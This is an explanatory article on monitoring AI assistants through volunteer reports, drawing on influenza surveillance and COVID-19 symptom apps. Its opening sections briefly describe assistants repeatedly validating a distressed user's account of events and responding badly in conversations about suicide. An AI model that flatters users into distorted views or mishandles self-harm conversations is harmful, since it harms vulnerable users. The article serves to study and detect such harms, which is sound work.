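# Public monitoring of AI assistants by volunteers: lessons from symptom reporting and syndromic surveillance

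## Diffuse harms, and how health agencies detect illness from imperfect reports

Public monitoring of AI assistants means collecting reports from people who use assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and searching those reports for harm that developers and outside testers have missed. It matters most for diffuse harm, which is spread thinly over many users and so can be seen in counts but rarely in any single case. Health agencies have long had to track influenza from partial and unreliable reports, and many of their terms and calculations apply to AI assistants with little change.

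Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. In each reply, the assistant may acknowledge the distress, offer a plausible interpretation and avoid prohibited content. But over many sessions it may keep validating the same account of events, and the user may find it harder to consider any other. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim to know how often it happens. If it happened to one in a thousand users of an assistant with 100 million users, it would affect 100,000 people, few of whom could point to a single reply that did the damage.

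A pre-release test would probably miss this, because testers mostly grade answers and every answer here would pass. A test could also miss advice that gets slightly worse, because detecting a small change takes a large sample. If bad answers rose from 1.0% to 1.1% of the total, a tester would need to grade about 160,000 answers from each of the old and new versions to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. A large developer could do that with automated grading, but somebody would first have to know which kind of bad answer to look for.

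A single complaint cannot settle the matter either. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that users who read their conversations one exchange at a time have little evidence of a drift that takes months, while the developer can see it in data from many users. If a user complains of growing isolation, the assistant may have contributed to it, the user may have turned to the assistant because of it, or both. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) concludes that individual reports make it possible to discover a harm, but somebody has to aggregate them before anyone can act.

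### The vocabulary of influenza surveillance

Many people who catch influenza stay at home and never take a test, so the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, has to estimate the number of illnesses. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) for the week ending November 21, 2026 put the season's total at at least 4.6 million. Public health laboratories reported 789 influenza viruses for that week.

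Any such estimate starts from a case definition, the fixed rule for deciding whether a report counts as a case. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* defines influenza-like illness as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or a sore throat. The rule does not mention the virus, so other respiratory infections with the same symptoms also count. Small differences in wording also matter. *Public health for the people* (Wójcik, Brownstein and colleagues, 2014) lists the definitions used by several volunteer surveys, including Australia's FluTracking, which required both fever and cough. A person with a fever and a sore throat but no cough would count as a case under the American rule but not the Australian one.

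The baseline is the level of reports or events expected when nothing unusual is happening. For the 2025–26 season, CDC set the national baseline for influenza-like illness at 3.1% of outpatient visits. It averaged the weeks with little influenza in the three preceding seasons and added two standard deviations, so that ordinary fluctuation would seldom exceed the baseline. Regional baselines ranged from 2.0% in the region that includes Iowa to 4.5% in the region that includes New York. A week at 3% would therefore be well above normal in Iowa's region but unremarkable in New York's.

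Ground truth is an independent, more trusted measurement used to check a monitoring system. For influenza, laboratory tests provide it. In mid-November, Rivers (2026) reported in the infectious disease newsletter *Outbreak Outlook* that influenza-like illness had risen from 2.8% to 3.2% of US outpatient visits, which is barely unusual against the previous season's baseline. The laboratory results were much clearer, with 11.3% of tests positive, compared with less than 2% in the same week a year earlier.

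The remaining terms describe ways of collecting data. Passive reporting means waiting for people to report a problem when they choose to. One school nurse might call the health department about an influenza outbreak in a classroom, while another might not. Active follow-up means asking a known group of people at set times whether they had a problem, as when a health department calls the same doctors every week to ask how many influenza patients they saw. According to CDC's 2001 guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems, Vermont compared the two methods for a range of notifiable diseases by adding weekly calls to a random sample of medical practices to the unsolicited reports it already received. Active follow-up costs money but finds more cases. In Kentucky in 1983, health workers who solicited reports of hepatitis A spent about $4,300 on staff and telephone calls and found nine more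 cases than passive reporting would have.

In participatory surveillance, volunteers regularly report their own condition, even when nothing is wrong. Members of the volunteer influenza cohorts, for example, receive a weekly email with questions about their symptoms. The healthy replies are valuable because they supply the denominator needed to calculate the rate of illness among respondents. In passive reporting, people who don't report may be healthy, indifferent or unaware that the reporting system exists.

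Syndromic surveillance is the monitoring of early, non-specific signs of illness, such as symptoms or online searches, before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. For example, a health department might count the patients who arrive at emergency departments with fever and cough, without waiting for their influenza test results. CDC's *About NSSP* states that 85% of US emergency departments send data to the national syndromic surveillance program, often within 24 hours. Signs can also come from outside medicine, such as the pharmacy purchases and school absences that Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues mention in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*. Syndromic and participatory surveillance overlap, since a weekly symptom survey of volunteers is both.

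### Three factors behind every count

A true report of harm exists only if somebody used the product, the use did harm, and the person who suffered the harm chose to report it. The expected number of reports is therefore a product of three quantities:

number of reports = exposure × harm rate per unit of exposure × reporting propensity

Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could occur, measured in whatever unit suits the harm, such as conversations, hours, or weeks of use by one person. Reporting propensity is the probability that a person who suffered harm files a report. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw counts of AI incidents from any source mix these factors.

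Suppose that use of an AI assistant doubles over a year while the rate of harm stays the same, and that a prominent news story makes people who were harmed 50% more likely to report it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (weeks of use by one person) | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harm rate per week of use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cases of harm | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Reporting propensity | 2% | 3% |
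| Reports | 200 | 600 |

Reports triple, although a week with the assistant is as risky as before. Cases of harm do double, which is concerning but calls for a different response than a worse model would. Nobody could distinguish the two situations using only the reports, because there would also be 600 if the harm rate tripled while use and the propensity to report stayed constant. Conversely, if the harm rate doubles while users tire of reporting and do so half as often, the count stays at 200 and the deterioration goes unnoticed.

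Populations can differ greatly in how likely ill people are to report their illness. According to Wójcik and colleagues, 25% of volunteers who had influenza-like illness in the 2006–07 season saw a health professional in the Netherlands, compared with 45% in Portugal and 76% in Belgium. For the same amount of illness, Belgian doctors would therefore have counted about three times as many cases as Dutch doctors. Researchers know this only because they asked the ill people directly, including those who had stayed at home.

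Mengesha and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a grave harm from chatbots. They asked how many US conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm involved an AI system encouraging the user or failing to discourage them. They started with OpenAI's October 2025 report that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by December 2025, so that share comes to almost 1.3 million people a week. These people were exposed to the possible harm, which occurred only in the conversations where the assistant responded badly.

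Mengesha and colleagues estimate that exposure rose from about 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harm rate therefore fell from 60% of exposed conversations to 33%. Anyone who tracked only the number of harmful conversations would have concluded that the assistants were getting more dangerous to use.

The direction of that result is more reliable than its size. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every company and every month, so their estimate of exposure grew only because the estimated number of users grew. The rate of bad responses came from OpenAI's own grading of its models on difficult conversations, which are unlikely to be typical. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for rough uncertainty in all the inputs, their model gave a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per use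 fell and a 10% probability that both had risen, with 32% unclassifiable. They judge this harm too private and diffuse for individual reporting to capture, so they used company data and relied on AI incident databases only for a lower bound.

### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and timeliness

The three-factor identity covers true reports, but real systems also collect mistaken ones, and epidemiologists judge a system partly by how it handles them. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the system detects. Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves out. Positive predictive value is the share of reported cases that are real.

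When a harm is rare, even a low rate of false positives can hide a real increase. Suppose 100,000 volunteers answer a weekly questionnaire about an assistant, and 1% of them have suffered some harm. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the questionnaire picks up 800 of the 1,000 true cases and 4,950 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 14%. If the true rate of harm doubles to 2%, the number of positive answers rises only 13%, from 5,750 to 6,500, which could easily be mistaken for noise. With a specificity of 99%, the same doubling would raise the count by 44%. A tighter case definition that improves specificity can therefore help a monitor more than adding many volunteers.

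A stricter rule usually also excludes some true cases. Buehler and colleagues note that a lower threshold for outbreak alarms catches more outbreaks but triggers more false alarms, each of which takes up investigators' time. How strict to be depends on the purpose. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which sorted 18 months of Reddit posts into a taxonomy of AI harms, favored sensitivity in order to catch emerging problems. The taxonomy includes addiction, dependency and over-reliance. Many posts in one of its categories were routine complaints about usability, which is tolerable in a search for new kinds of harm but would be a serious defect in an estimate of how common those harms are.

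According to CDC, a system that misses most cases can still track a trend as long as its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. But a change in sensitivity can look like a change in illness, and CDC names heightened public awareness as one cause. The news story in the worked example is a cause of this kind. Investigators of a suspected outbreak often begin by checking whether an apparent increase in illness is only a change in sensitivity.

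Timeliness is how quickly information moves from one step of a system to the next. Buehler and colleagues divide the interval into stages: exposure, symptoms, a visit or purchase, data capture and processing, an alert, an investigation and an intervention. Delay can build up at any stage. In one study that CDC cites, health officials typically learned of a case of shigellosis, a bacterial infection of the gut, 11 days after symptoms began, which was long enough for two more rounds of infection. Detecting cases quickly matters less for conditions that develop slowly. For these, CDC suggests, it may matter more to learn quickly who is exposed and to what. Growing dependence on an assistant seems to develop slowly too, so a monitor would need a prompt record of which model and features people were using, even if the harm took months to show.

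### What to ask of any monitoring system

Few systems publish good figures for all of these measures, but three simpler questions are enough to compare them: who takes part, what counts as normal, and what, if anything, were the results checked against?

Who takes part determines whose exposure the system covers and how readily those people report. It also determines which harms the system can find, since a group that never joins can suffer badly without affecting the count. Li and colleagues caution that even among those who do join, an average can conceal a harmed subgroup.

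A normal level of reports will often be harder to establish for AI assistants than for influenza. CDC could use quiet weeks from three seasons. A developer that replaces its model every few months has no comparable period to draw on, and its number of users may also be growing.

Checking against independent data is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Measuring sensitivity requires an outside source that can reveal the cases the system missed, and no laboratory test exists for dependence on a chatbot. The closest substitute may be developers' own conversation records. Lange argues that developers have a duty to search those records for accumulating harm and to let independent reviewers judge how well they do it, but concedes that closer observation also gives developers more power over their users.

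## Volunteer influenza cohorts: Influenzanet, FluTracking and Flu Near You

Researchers have run volunteer influenza cohorts for more than twenty years in countries where doctors and laboratories also track influenza. The cohorts therefore provide unusually good evidence on how reliable volunteers' reports are.

Influenzanet, the oldest of the three, is a network of national websites that started in the Netherlands and Belgium in 2003 and had more than 36,000 volunteers in the 2015–16 season. Its British member, FluSurvey, began during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the UK Health Security Agency now runs it. FluTracking, in Australia, grew from 400 participants in 2006 to 45,068 in the week ending August 2, 2026, according to the Immunisation Coalition's *Influenza Statistics* (2026). Flu Near You began collecting reports in the United States and Canada in 2011.

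### From registration to a weekly rate

In *Influenzanet*, Koppeschaar, Colizza and colleagues (2017) describe a procedure that the other cohorts follow with small changes. Volunteers register on their national website and fill in an intake questionnaire about age, household, work, health and vaccination. Every week they receive an email with a link to a short list of symptoms, which includes "no symptoms". Those who tick a symptom answer a few more questions, such as when it began and whether they missed work or saw a doctor. Volunteers can also answer for children or elderly relatives.

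The researchers then apply a case definition to the answers. Since 2011–12, Influenzanet has used the definition recommended by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), which requires a sudden onset, at least one general symptom (fever or chills, malaise, headache or muscle pain) and at least one respiratory symptom (cough, sore throat or shortness of breath). An older Influenzanet definition also required a temperature of at least 38°C. A person who suddenly develops a headache and a sore throat but no fever meets only the ECDC definition. Because the researchers keep the individual symptoms, they can recalculate past seasons under a new definition, but only if the form listed the symptoms it uses. The earliest forms omitted some, so comparisons with those years have to use the older definition.

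The weekly rate is usually the number of reports that meet the definition divided by all reports received that week. In the worst week of the 2024–25 winter, about 73 of every 1,000 FluSurvey participants in England who replied had influenza-like illness (Green, Mellor and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring influenza-like symptoms in the UK through participatory surveillance*). Over two winters, 77% of the 68,149 forms listed no symptoms, and these forms supply most of the denominator. If only people with symptoms had replied in that worst week, the same cases would have made up roughly a quarter of the replies, and nobody could have worked out how common the illness was.

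Healthy people have little reason to fill in a form, so the organizers try to make it quick. FluSurvey participants without symptoms took a median of 26 seconds in 2024–25, compared with 99 seconds for those with symptoms. *Insights From Flutracking* (Dalton, Carlson and colleagues, 2017) reports that a participant who answers "no" to fever or cough finishes FluTracking's form in under five seconds. Dalton and colleagues turned down requests to add more symptoms because they doubted that a slightly better case definition would justify a longer form.

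The same answers can also produce very different figures depending on whether the unit is a form or a participant. In *Incidence and risk factors for influenza-like-illness in the UK*, Adler, Eames and colleagues (2014) found influenza-like illness in 6.0% of FluSurvey forms from 2012–13, but 46.1% of participants had it at least once that season. A monitor of AI assistants would likewise have to choose between reporting the share of weeks with a problem and the share of users who ever had one.

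### Who joins and who stays

*The representativeness of a European multi-center network for influenza-like-illness participatory surveillance* (Cantarelli, Debin and colleagues, 2014) compared 25,481 Influenzanet participants in seven countries with national statistics. It included only people who had completed at least three weekly forms in the 2011–12 season. Participants were older and more often female than the general population, and much better educated in the three countries with comparable data. FluSurvey participants show similar differences more than a decade later.

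| Trait | Volunteers | Population | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, seven countries, 2011–12 | 56.8% | 50.9% | Cantarelli and colleagues |
| Average age, Netherlands, 2011–12 | 51.6 | 40.8 | Cantarelli and colleagues |
| Higher education, ages 15–64, Portugal, 2011–12 | 80.2% | 15.6% | Cantarelli and colleagues |
| Aged 65 or over, UK, 2024–25 | 45% | 18.6% | Green and colleagues |
| Bachelor's degree or higher, UK, 2024–25 | 71% | 33.6% | Green and colleagues |
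| Influenza vaccination at 65 or over, England, 2024–25 | 89.8% | 77.8% | Green and colleagues |

The ways volunteers differ from the general population vary by country, so a correction that works in one country may fail in another. Men outnumbered women among volunteers in Belgium and Italy. French volunteers smoked about as much as other French people, while volunteers elsewhere smoked less than the general population.

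Volunteer cohorts also change over time. In 2009, 54% of FluSurvey's volunteers were between 25 and 44. People of 65 or over made up 11% of the cohort in 2012–13, less than their 17% share of the population, but 45% by 2024–25. Older volunteers report less illness. In 2012–13, influenza-like illness appeared in 2.9% of their forms, compared with 6% to 8% in the younger groups. An aging cohort could therefore show a falling rate of illness even if the rate at every age stayed the same.

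Recruitment methods partly explain this. FluTracking started with an email to about 7,000 health service employees, and for several years its staff telephoned about 500 large organizations a year to ask them to forward an invitation. They chose employers whose staff sat at computers and had some autonomy, which excluded call centers. Later they emailed existing participants and asked them to invite friends. Asking for "3 friends" brought in 182 people per 1,000 emails, compared with 79 when the request was for "friends". These methods are cheap and effective, but they tend to recruit people who resemble the existing members.

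How participants are recruited also seems to affect whether they stay. For *Association between Recruitment Methods and Attrition in Internet-Based Studies*, Bajardi, Paolotti and colleagues (2014) followed nine cohorts, seven of them from Influenzanet, to see whether participants were still active after an initial period. In the UK, 73% of those who had heard of the study through newspapers, television or other offline media were still reporting after one to two months, compared with 36% of those who had found it online. In France, online recruits were more likely to stay (67% against 56%). Across all nine cohorts, the odds of staying were 26% lower for online recruits, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% lower to 2% higher. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a new system should expect, and its organizers would need to record how each participant had found it.

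Established cohorts can retain most of their members. Of the people who completed a FluTracking survey in the first month of the 2015 season, 78% completed at least 90% of the season's 26 surveys. FluTracking does not pay participants, and long-standing participants told its staff that the survey was quick and that they felt useful. In the Netherlands, an average of 76% of active Influenzanet participants returned the following season. New systems may do much worse. In a South African pilot in 2022, only 80 of 210 participants counted as active, and 23% took part in a typical week, according to *Feasibility of a Pilot Crowdsourced Syndromic and Virological Surveillance Platform*.

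Enlarging a cohort does not correct the bias that arises when the people who join differ from the rest of the population. *Combining Participatory Influenza Surveillance with Modeling and Forecasting* (Brownstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation designed to measure this bias. The researchers surveyed about 600 residents of Delhi through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They then built a simulated population of the city, identified the simulated people who matched the respondents in age, sex and household size, and simulated an influenza epidemic in the whole population. With a slowly spreading virus, a sample like the survey's underestimated the share of people infected by 10.0 percentage points. Of this error, 7.9 points arose because the kind of people who responded differed from the rest of the city, and 2.1 points because the sample was small. With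 a faster-spreading virus, this difference accounted for 6.3 of 9.9 points.

More respondents of the same kind would have reduced only the smaller part of the error. The exact proportions may not apply to influenza volunteers, who are older than Mechanical Turk workers and are unpaid. The simulation also left out mistaken answers and could not match respondents on income or internet access. But in any open system, including very large ones such as the ZOE COVID-19 symptom app, adding similar respondents reduces only part of the error.

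### People who join because they are ill

Some people sign up for an influenza survey because they have just fallen ill. This causes first-report bias, in which a participant's first report is more likely than later ones to describe an illness. FluSurvey's organizers noticed it in 2009, and also suspected that newcomers were describing illnesses from weeks before they registered. Many people who join because they are ill soon stop reporting. Among Flu Near You users in 2014–15, the odds of submitting more than three reports were 78% lower for those whose first report described influenza-like illness.

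A modest number of newcomers can distort the weekly rate. Suppose a cohort has 5,000 regular participants, 2% of whom are ill, and a news story brings in 500 newcomers, 20% of whom are ill. The cohort's rate rises from 2.0% to 3.6% (200 of 5,500), although no more people in the country are ill. Something like this happened to Flu Near You in January 2013, when its rate jumped after the system appeared on NBC's evening news. Baltrusaitis, Brownstein and colleagues (2018) describe the jump in a comparison of five influenza-tracking systems.

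One remedy is to delete implausible jumps. Analysts of Flu Near You have removed any weekly change more than ten standard deviations from the average change over the previous four weeks. This is reasonable for influenza, which takes weeks to build up as it spreads from person to person, but it would be risky for AI assistants, because an update can reach every user on the same day and could cause a real jump in complaints.

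A more common remedy is to discard each new participant's first report. Researchers may also require a minimum number of reports, or count people as participants only in the weeks around their reports. *The potential value of crowdsourced surveillance systems in supplementing sentinel influenza networks* (Guerrisi, Turbelin and colleagues, 2018) tested such inclusion rules on data from GrippeNet, the French member of Influenzanet, which had about 5,000 participants a week. In the 2012/13 and 2013/14 seasons, France had two networks of doctors, one counting influenza-like illness and the other a broader category, acute respiratory infection. Guerrisi and colleagues measured agreement mainly by correlation, which is 1 when two curves rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

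| Correlation with doctor networks | 2012/13, influenza-like illness | 2012/13, acute respiratory infection | 2013/14, influenza-like illness | 2013/14, acute respiratory infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| First reports dropped | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| First reports dropped, repeat episodes merged, at least two reports per person | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

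Dropping first reports made a large difference in 2012/13 because it removed a large peak at the start of the season that neither network of doctors had recorded. It hardly affected the correlations in 2013/14, perhaps because about two thirds of that season's participants had taken part the year before. First-report bias is therefore likely to be worst in a new system or after a burst of publicity, when organizers most want to know whether the system works.

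The choice of rule for regular participation changed the apparent size of an epidemic but had little effect on its timing. When Guerrisi and colleagues counted only people who had reported that week, the estimated rates moved further from the doctors' figures because the denominator shrank, but the correlations stayed high.

The case definition also mattered. Under the ECDC definition, volunteer reports correlated closely with doctors' counts of acute respiratory infection (0.96 and 0.93 in the two seasons) but less closely with their counts of influenza-like illness (0.85 and 0.66). For influenza-like illness, a definition that required fever worked best, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.91. Guerrisi and colleagues compared seven definitions over only two seasons, so the highest correlations are probably a little inflated.

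Dropping reports can bias the results. In 2012–13, a rule requiring at least two forms removed 1,511 of FluSurvey's 5,943 participants. These included 47% of those aged 18 to 24 but only 17% of those aged 45 to 64, which made an already unrepresentative cohort less representative. In 2024–25, omitting first reports cut FluSurvey's peak from 73 to 53 cases per 1,000 participants. Some of that reduction may be a valid correction. But people who have just reported an illness may be less likely to report another in the following weeks, so omitting first reports can also remove real cases. Green and colleagues instead recommend treating weeks with many new registrations with caution.

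### What weighting can correct

Post-stratification reweights the sample so that its known traits match the population's. Suppose a cohort has roughly FluSurvey's recent age structure, and illness is about as common in each group as it was in 2012–13.

| | Share of volunteers | Share of population | Ill in a given week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 55% | 81% | 7% |
| 65 or over | 45% | 19% | 3% |

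The unweighted rate is 0.55 × 7% + 0.45 × 3% = 5.2%. Replacing the volunteers' age shares with the population's gives 0.81 × 7% + 0.19 × 3% = 6.2%. This weighting counts each younger volunteer as about one and a half people and each older volunteer as less than half a person.

The calculation assumes that volunteers under 65 are as likely to report illness as other people under 65. Suppose instead that people in this age group who worry about their health notice and report symptoms in 8% of weeks, and the others in 4%. If worriers make up three quarters of the younger volunteers but a quarter of the younger population, the rate is 7% among those volunteers and 5% in that population. Weighting by age would then have raised the estimate from 5.2% to 6.2%, further from the correct overall figure of 4.6%.

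Researchers could weight by concern about health only if they knew how common it was among both volunteers and the general population. Vaccination status is a partial substitute because national figures exist. But volunteers are more likely to be vaccinated, and Adler and colleagues found that unvaccinated participants had nearly twice the odds of reporting influenza-like illness. Worry may therefore raise a cohort's rate while vaccination lowers it, and the net error could go in either direction. Even basic weighting is harder for AI assistants because no census records how heavily people use them.

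Weighting is also less reliable when some groups have few participants. Green and colleagues weighted FluSurvey by age and sex, which raised the 2024–25 peak from 73 to 99.5 cases per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 75 to 126). Only about 320 participants were under 45, though more than half of the UK population is. Just 32 of them were children, so Green and colleagues had to combine everyone under 45 into a single age band. Weighting could make that band count for more, but most of the answers within it still came from people aged 35 to 44.

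### Inviting a random sample

Sweden tried to avoid self-selection by inviting a random sample of people, drawn within age groups from the population register. In October 2013 its public health agency sent letters to 34,748 people, asking them to join a cohort called Hälsorapport. Pini, Merk and colleagues (2017), in *High added value of a population-based participatory surveillance system*, report that 3,245 people, or 9.3%, joined. These participants answered 81% of the weekly questionnaires over a full year, and only 30 asked to leave.

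People still selected themselves, but at a later stage, when they decided whether to accept the invitation. Among people with at least three years of post-secondary education, 22% accepted, compared with 3.3% of those with only primary schooling. As a result, 74% of participants had some post-secondary education, compared with 35% of the population. This imbalance is about as large as FluSurvey's, although anyone can join FluSurvey.

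Pini and colleagues argue that a cohort drawn from the population, unlike an open cohort, can produce estimates of incidence after weighting. Their argument would be stronger if more people had accepted the invitation, because weighting cannot show whether the 91% who did not join were ill as often as people of the same age and education who did. The main advantage of the Swedish design is that the agency knew whom it had invited and could calculate how uptake varied by group, which is impossible in an open cohort because nobody knows who saw the invitation and ignored it.

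Hälsorapport may also have missed an influenza peak. Its rate of influenza-like illness showed no clear peak, but an estimate of doctor visits based on searches of a medical website did. The correlation between the two was 0.63. Pini and colleagues suggest that patients and doctors behave differently when they know influenza is circulating, so visits can peak more sharply than illness does. Another possible explanation is the case definition. Hälsorapport used the European definition, which does not require fever and which in France had tracked influenza-like illness less well than a definition that did. Participants had no laboratory tests, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

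### Agreement with doctors and laboratories

At the national level, volunteer cohorts usually follow the same winter curve as official data. Between 2012 and 2016, Flu Near You received about 9,700 reports a week, and its national data had a correlation of 0.81 with CDC's figures on doctor visits. The median correlation was 0.74 for regions and 0.55 for states. A typical state had 128 reports a week. Baltrusaitis and colleagues found that agreement fell sharply below about 250 reports a week, and that extra reports above this number helped less and less. Even with many reports, the correlation leveled off between 0.8 and 0.9, which is to be expected because about 65% of Flu Near You participants with influenza-like illness did not seek medical care and so never entered CDC's data.

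Influenza rises and falls every winter, so volunteers' reports can correlate highly with CDC's figures while adding little new information. In 2013–15, a model using only CDC's past figures achieved a correlation of 0.95 with the next week's figure. Adding Flu Near You raised the correlation to 0.96 and reduced the average error by 10%. The volunteers supplied some new information, but much less than the correlation of 0.81 might suggest.

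The cohorts' estimates of how much illness there is match doctors' figures far less closely. In six Dutch winters, between 6% and 14% of Influenzanet volunteers had influenza-like illness, compared with 0.8% to 2% of patients in the national network of doctors. Most of the gap may come from people who did not see a doctor, but differences in case definition and in who volunteers could also contribute. A cohort therefore needs its own baseline. The usual European method of setting epidemic thresholds requires at least six consecutive seasons of data, according to Guerrisi and colleagues.

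Volunteers' reports have sometimes been right when official counts were misleading. During the 2009 pandemic, laboratories in New South Wales confirmed 1,167 influenza cases in the worst week, about nine times the peak of 2007 and 17 times that of 2008. FluTracking's rate of fever and cough peaked at 6.8%, below the 2007 peak (9.4%) and only slightly above the 2008 peak (5.8%). *Online Flutracking Survey of Influenza-like Illness during Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, Australia* (Carlson, Dalton and colleagues, 2010) reports that health officials were at first suspicious of this result. Later estimates of infection and the state's death records supported it. The official counts had risen far faster than illness in the community because doctors had tested more people and worried patients had gone to hospital more readily.

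Official counts still have this weakness. In an SBS News article on Australia's record influenza notifications, *'Concerning' or a sign of 'good things'?*, the epidemiological modeler James McCaw estimates that fewer than one infection in 100 becomes a reported case. He adds that patients have become steadily more likely to seek tests, and doctors to order them.

Case counts are distorted by changes in how many ill people seek medical help, and England's FluSurvey volunteers provided a way to measure this during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Officials estimated the number of people ill by dividing the number who had sought help by the share of ill people who seek it. They had not measured that share, so they assumed it was 30% at first and rose to 50% when a telephone and internet service opened in July. In *Using an online survey of healthcare-seeking behaviour to estimate the magnitude*,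 Brooks-Pollock, Tilston and colleagues (2011) instead used the answers of FluSurvey participants who had been ill, and found that the share had fallen from 43% to 32% as public anxiety faded.

The direction of the change greatly affects the estimated number of cases. If 1,000 people with influenza seek help, there are about 2,300 cases if they make up 43% of the total and about 3,100 if they make up 32%. Under the official assumption, the same 1,000 people would have produced a decline from 3,300 cases to 2,000. Using the volunteers' answers, Brooks-Pollock and colleagues estimated 1.1 million cases in 2009, compared with the best official estimate of 780,000. Their estimate peaked in October rather than July, which fitted the deaths better because 80% had occurred in the autumn wave. It also lowered the estimated death rate from 26 to 17 per 100,000 cases.

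The estimate has a wide confidence interval, from 860,000 to 1.6 million, and it depends on volunteers seeking care about as often as other people of their age and sex. The share who seek care also varies with the case definition. In Denmark in 2013–14, 22% of volunteers who met the ECDC definition saw a doctor, compared with 34% of those who met the older definition, which included fever. Still, this method may be the most useful precedent for AI assistants. Even if a cohort is too small or unusual to measure how common a harm is, researchers could ask the members who experienced it whether they complained to the developer. The answers would give a rough estimate of how often people report the harm, which would help in interpreting the developer's much larger number of complaints.

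The most recent FluSurvey results show that a small cohort can still track an epidemic after COVID-19 changed the viruses in circulation and people's testing habits. FluSurvey had a total of 2,273 participants in 2024–25, and its unweighted rate had a correlation of 0.88 with influenza hospital admissions in the same week and 0.73 with visits to family doctors a week later. It gave no earlier warning than laboratory testing, since its correlation with the share of positive tests was strongest (also 0.88) when FluSurvey's figures lagged by a week. The weighted rates often matched official data less closely than the unweighted rates. Green and colleagues think this may be because hospital patients, like FluSurvey's volunteers, are mostly older.

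These correlations come from one 20-week season with a lot of influenza and relatively little COVID-19. Participants took a test during 183 episodes of influenza-like illness that season, of which 14 were positive for influenza alone and 15 for the COVID-19 virus alone. The correlations with influenza data would probably be weaker in a winter with large waves of both diseases.

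## Two very large COVID-19 samples: the ZOE app and the Facebook survey

During the COVID-19 pandemic, two projects collected symptom reports on a far larger scale than any influenza cohort. The ZOE app had more than 4.5 million contributors by February 2021, and a survey of Facebook users in the United States received about 250,000 responses a week. Both produced useful results but also some badly wrong figures. Because governments were testing random samples and counting vaccinations at the same time, researchers could measure the errors and investigate their causes.

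### How ZOE turned symptom reports into case counts

The London health company ZOE launched the app in the UK on March 24, 2020, with help from researchers at King's College London. Users entered their age, sex and other details once, then reported every day whether they felt well and, if not, which symptoms they had. They also entered the results of any COVID-19 tests. Sudre, Keshet and colleagues (2021), in *Anosmia, ageusia, and other COVID-19-like symptoms*, counted 3.4 million adult users in the UK, excluding health workers, by the end of July 2020. Women made up 61.5% of them, compared with 50.8% of UK adults.

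From April 26, 2020, the UK health department supplied tests for ZOE to offer its users. ZOE invited people who had reported being healthy twice in nine days and then reported feeling unwell. This rule excluded people who installed the app only after falling ill, which dealt with the first-report bias of the influenza cohorts.

The tests let ZOE estimate how many ill users had COVID-19 rather than a cold. ZOE's *COVID estimates revised after change to methodology* (2021) describes the calculation. ZOE multiplied the share of contributors who became ill each day by the share of their tests that were positive, then scaled the result up to the UK population. For example, if 0.2% of contributors fell ill on a given day and 10% of their tests were positive, 0.02% of contributors would be new cases, which scales up to about 13,000 people in a population of 67 million.

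### Loss of smell, local outbreaks and hospital admissions

The app's best-known result linked loss of smell to COVID-19. *Real-time tracking of self-reported symptoms to predict potential COVID-19* (2020) reported that 65% of users who tested positive had lost their sense of smell or taste, compared with 22% of those who tested negative. Tests were scarce that spring, so the 18,401 users who had taken one were an unusual group, and the finding might have been due to who could get a test.

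Sudre and colleagues made that explanation much less likely. They compared the app with the Facebook survey and an Israeli questionnaire, using data from three countries with different testing rules. The odds of a positive test were about 17 times higher for people who had lost their sense of smell or taste, about 6 times higher for those with a fever, and about 4 times higher for those with a cough. Loss of smell or taste ranked first across the platforms, even though they recruited people differently.

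The app could also locate outbreaks. *Detecting COVID-19 infection hotspots in England using large-scale self-reported data* (Varsavsky, Graham and colleagues, 2021) analyzed reports from 2.8 million users in England. According to a summary by the University of Washington's Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), its estimates identified 15 of the 20 areas with the highest incidence in government test data. ZOE needed a large sample for this, because a cohort of 5,000 people spread across England would have had only a handful of members in most districts.

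Researchers at Lund and Uppsala universities ran a Swedish version with 143,531 participants and used it to predict hospital admissions a week ahead. *App-based COVID-19 syndromic surveillance and prediction of hospital admissions* (Kennedy, Fitipaldi and colleagues, 2022) describes how they first used 19,161 participants with test results to learn which combinations of symptoms indicated COVID-19. They applied the resulting model to everyone's daily reports, weighted the results by age and sex, and adjusted the overall level to match a national survey that had tested 2,957 people. To predict admissions, they combined the estimated prevalence in each region with its current hospital admissions.

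In the first wave, the median error of these predictions was 25.9% in the five most populous regions, compared with 30.3% for a similar model that used officially reported cases. In the second wave, when testing was widely available, the app's model did slightly worse than the model based on official cases (26.8% against 25.9%). The app therefore helped most when official data were poor. Its estimates also showed a peak in September 2020, when other respiratory infections were spreading, that appeared in neither hospital admissions nor confirmed cases. Kennedy and colleagues could remove most of this false peak afterward by letting the link between symptoms and COVID-19 change over time, but anyone using the estimates that September would have seen a rise in COVID-19 that wasn't real.

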